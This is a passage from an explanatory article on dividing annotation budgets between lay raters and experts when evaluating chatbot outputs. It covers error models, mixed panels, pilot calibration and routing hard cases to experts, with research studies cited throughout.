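For a fixed number of ratings, the last formula gives the smallest error when each rating goes to a different output. Some research on annotation budgets supports this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd raters checked explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. For most budgets, one or two raters per input gave the smallest error, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

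Spreading ratings over many outputs can still require many raters. A rater's personal taste is mostly noise when 25 people rate one output, but it recurs in every label if that person rates the whole dataset. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxic-language dataset when the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items.

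More raters don't always help when a developer also wants to estimate how reliable each rater is. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that spreading a small number of comparisons over many judges can make a ranking worse, because each judge contributes too little data. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improved the ranking.

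More efficient sampling mostly reduces noise. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) work out which comparisons to buy so that the confidence intervals around a ranking of chatbots are as narrow as the budget allows. They estimate the ranking implied by raters' preferences, so if the raters share a bias toward confident prose, the ranking will still reflect that bias, only with narrower confidence intervals.

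### How many lay raters equal one expert

The appeal of crowd ratings goes back to an early study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). The researchers asked ten crowd raters to score each of 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was, and paid $2 in total for the 7,000 scores. Six experts had already scored the same headlines, and the researchers compared the crowd's averages and each expert's scores with those of the other experts.

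On average, four crowd raters matched one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

The result for fear looks like shared error but could be noise. A single crowd rater's fear scores correlated at 0.42 with the experts' average, compared with 0.69 for ten crowd raters together and 0.71 for one expert. If adding raters had kept improving the correlation along the same curve, about 15 crowd raters would have matched the expert.

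Using four lay raters in place of each expert is not a safe rule for rating chatbots. Most people can tell whether a headline is sad, but adding lay raters doesn't help if none of them knows about methotrexate. The headline ratings were also judged against the experts' opinions, so errors the experts shared could not be detected. On a different task with 177 examples, the crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the researchers found that the crowd was right.

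Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the scores from the words in a headline. On five of the seven scales, a program trained on one crowd score per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's scores. Snow and colleagues suggest that individuals, including experts, tend to have strong biases, and that combining scores from several people diluted these biases in the crowd's data. A developer who can afford 200 expert ratings should therefore divide them among several experts.

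### Mixed panels

The break-even budget answers an all-or-nothing question, but a developer can also hire both groups. Let $E$ be the error of the experts' average and $L$ the error of the lay raters' average. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight for the experts' average is $L/(E+L)$, and the combined error is

$$\frac{EL}{E+L}$$

This is smaller than either error alone. The table uses the same invented figures as before. Its last column assumes the worst plausible case, in which each group's shared error is perfectly correlated with the other's, for example because a confident tone sways both groups.

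| Budget per output (dollars) | Lay raters only | Experts only | Mixed panel | Mixed, shared errors unrelated | Mixed, shared errors perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1 expert, 5 lay | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1 expert, 25 lay | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 2 experts, 25 lay | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A panel of one expert and five lay raters, which costs $60, can do better than two experts, who cost $100. The mixed panel loses its advantage only in the last row of the table, and only if experts and lay raters share their errors completely.

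The benefit depends on weighting the groups separately. If the developer gives one expert's rating the same weight as each of 25 lay ratings, the expert has almost no influence, and the error is 0.32 instead of 0.21.

*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. Annotators with different costs, biases and noise estimate what would have happened under another decision, such as a different treatment. Two sources with opposite biases can be less biased together than either is alone. For instance, if lay raters score warm answers too generously and clinicians score them too harshly, the errors partly cancel.

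Extra ratings can also do harm when a developer averages biased ratings with better data, because the bias may add more error than the extra ratings remove. In two tests, one method of dividing the annotation budget reduced the error by about 21 and 11 per cent compared with buying no annotations. Those tests used simulated medical data and AI annotators, so they don't establish how much the method would reduce error with real doctors and crowds.

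A few accurate labels can be valuable even when most of the data is cheap. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between true labels and cheaper judgments of which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. A mixture can be best, depending on how much information the cheaper judgments provide for their price. Without any true labels, however, the estimate doesn't converge on the right value, no matter how much data the developer buys. In the test on real data, the researchers derived the cheaper judgments from people's actual scores, so these judgments added no errors and would be more useful than those of hurried crowd raters.

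Experts' labels can also reveal which lay raters to trust. Snow and colleagues used a small set of expert-labelled examples to estimate how often each crowd rater was right, then weighted their votes accordingly. In a simplified version of the method, a rater with accuracy $a$ gets the weight

$$\log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. Calibrating raters this way raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.4 percentage points on two tasks. Unlike weighting by confidence, it gives more weight to raters who have been right before. But it can't correct the answer to a question that nearly all the raters get wrong, including those who are usually reliable.

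### Better instructions and more time

A developer can also spend money on improving lay raters' judgments. In the English–Russian translation study, lay raters who had the professionals' instructions and took about five minutes per passage found most of what the professionals found, while hurried raters missed far more.

Giving raters more time makes each rating more expensive, so it has to reduce error enough to justify the expense. Suppose, again with invented figures, that giving lay raters five times as long raises the cost of each rating from $2 to $10, halves their shared error to 0.15 and lowers their noise to 0.7. At $150 per output, 15 of these slower raters have an error of 0.20, slightly below the 0.22 of three experts. The budget at which experts break even with lay raters rises from $92 to $180.

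Clearer instructions may be cheaper still, because the developer writes them once and uses them for every rating. Experts can help by improving the instructions instead of rating individual outputs. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave feedback on cases where several AI models disagreed, and AI models used that feedback to revise their labelling instructions. The revised instructions eventually worked better than a set that experts had written by hand. The raters in that study were AI models, so human raters might not benefit as much.

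Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined instructions with tools. Their human raters followed a protocol for each type of task, had to use a search engine when checking facts, and had an AI model run any code whose correctness they were judging. When the researchers compared different versions of the method, the results indicated that the protocol improved the resulting reward models. Searching and running code help raters who lack knowledge, but they may do less to reduce the influence of tone, and raters who rely on an AI assistant may adopt its mistakes.

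### A pilot with known answers

In a real project, a developer has to estimate $T$ and $V$. Agreement among raters isn't enough to estimate them from, because the lay panel in *SummEval* was highly reliable even though its scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. The developer needs a sample of outputs whose quality is known independently of both groups, such as outputs with errors planted by researchers or code that automatic tests can check.

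Both groups rate the sample without seeing each other's scores, with several raters per output. Suppose each output has $r$ raters from a group, and $d_j$ is their average score minus the known score. The variance among raters of the same output, averaged over all the outputs, gives an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the noise. The variance of $d_j$ from one output to the next contains the shared error and what is left of the noise, so

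$$\hat{T} = \operatorname{Var}(d_j) - \frac{\hat{V}}{r}$$

If five lay raters score each output and each rater's noise variance is 1.0, the noise variance of their average is 1.0/5 = 0.20. If the variance of $d_j$ is 0.50, the estimated variance of the shared error is then 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. This estimate excludes any constant generosity, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the variance of $d_j$.

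Small pilots give imprecise estimates. With 60 outputs and normally distributed errors, the 95 per cent interval around that estimate is about 0.12 to 0.48. Even if the experts' figures were known exactly, the break-even budget could be from about $50 to over $300. With 240 outputs, the range would narrow to roughly $70 to $145. A developer whose budget falls inside the range has little reason to choose only one group and should consider a mixed panel.

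The sample should resemble the outputs the developer will later need to rate. If the planted errors are unusually obvious, lay raters will look better than they are. Writing some of the sample in confident prose and some in hesitant prose would also show whether the shared error depends on tone, which matters most for training.

### Sending experts the outputs where lay raters fail

An average value of $T$ can hide large differences between types of output. Suppose the lay raters' shared error is 0.05 on four-fifths of the outputs and 1.30 on the remaining fifth, which averages to the earlier 0.30. The developer could give each of the easier outputs to ten lay raters and each of the hard ones to two experts. This would cost an average of $36 per output and give an average error of 0.18. Hiring three experts for every output would cost $150 per output and give an average error of 0.22.

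The calculation assumes that the developer can recognise the hard outputs. If the developer mistook a quarter of them for easy ones, the average error would rise to about 0.24, which is still lower than the error from having two experts rate everything for $100.

Disagreement among lay raters does not reliably identify the hard outputs. If each rater has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the vote will usually be close and the developer may notice. But if each has a 10 per cent chance, for instance because nearly everyone assumes that tablets are taken daily, the vote will be almost unanimous and wrong. It is safer to use the pilot to learn which topics and kinds of error lay raters tend to get wrong, and to send all such outputs to experts. Experts should also check a random sample of the rest, including unanimous votes.

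Liu and colleagues automated part of this process. In each of eight rounds, they tested their reward model against labels that people had carefully checked. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled examples. AI judges then labelled these, using checked examples as a guide. A developer could instead send the retrieved examples to experts.

The budget for expert checks should allow for mistakes in choosing which items to check. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system in which one AI labels the data, another flags doubtful labels, and people correct them. In theory, the share of labels that people need to check equals the first AI's error rate. The flagging missed some errors, so checking only that share left a gap in performance. A buffer of 10 per cent nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets.

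A developer should repeat the pilot with fresh outputs whenever the model changes substantially. A better model may stop making the mistakes that lay raters catch but keep making the ones they miss, which raises their shared error. Training on the raters' preferences can have the same effect, because it rewards outputs whose mistakes they miss. The experts' shared error may also rise as models become more capable than they are, in which case paying for experts improves accuracy less than it did in the first pilot.

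### When lay raters are the right authority

All these calculations measure error against a true quality. If the developer wants to know whether patients understand an explanation, its true quality is how well they do. Doctors may share the error of overrating its clarity, because they already know what it means. Likewise, users are the authority on whether a supportive answer made them feel heard, and general readers on which of two stories they enjoyed more.

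For such questions, disagreement can be part of the answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* notes that variation among people's labels is not necessarily noise, and uses the whole distribution of human answers as its target. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen users prefer one answer, the true share among all users is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Three experts could give only a very rough estimate of that share, even if they had the same tastes as users.

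The lay raters also have to resemble the people who will use the product. Young, healthy Prolific participants could be a poor guide to whether older patients with rheumatoid arthritis understand an answer about methotrexate, and hiring thousands more of them wouldn't help.

Many outputs raise both kinds of question, and the developer can ask each group only what it is qualified to judge. Doctors could check that each answer gives the weekly dose and mentions the main risks. Patients could then read the answers that pass and explain in their own words when they would take the tablets.
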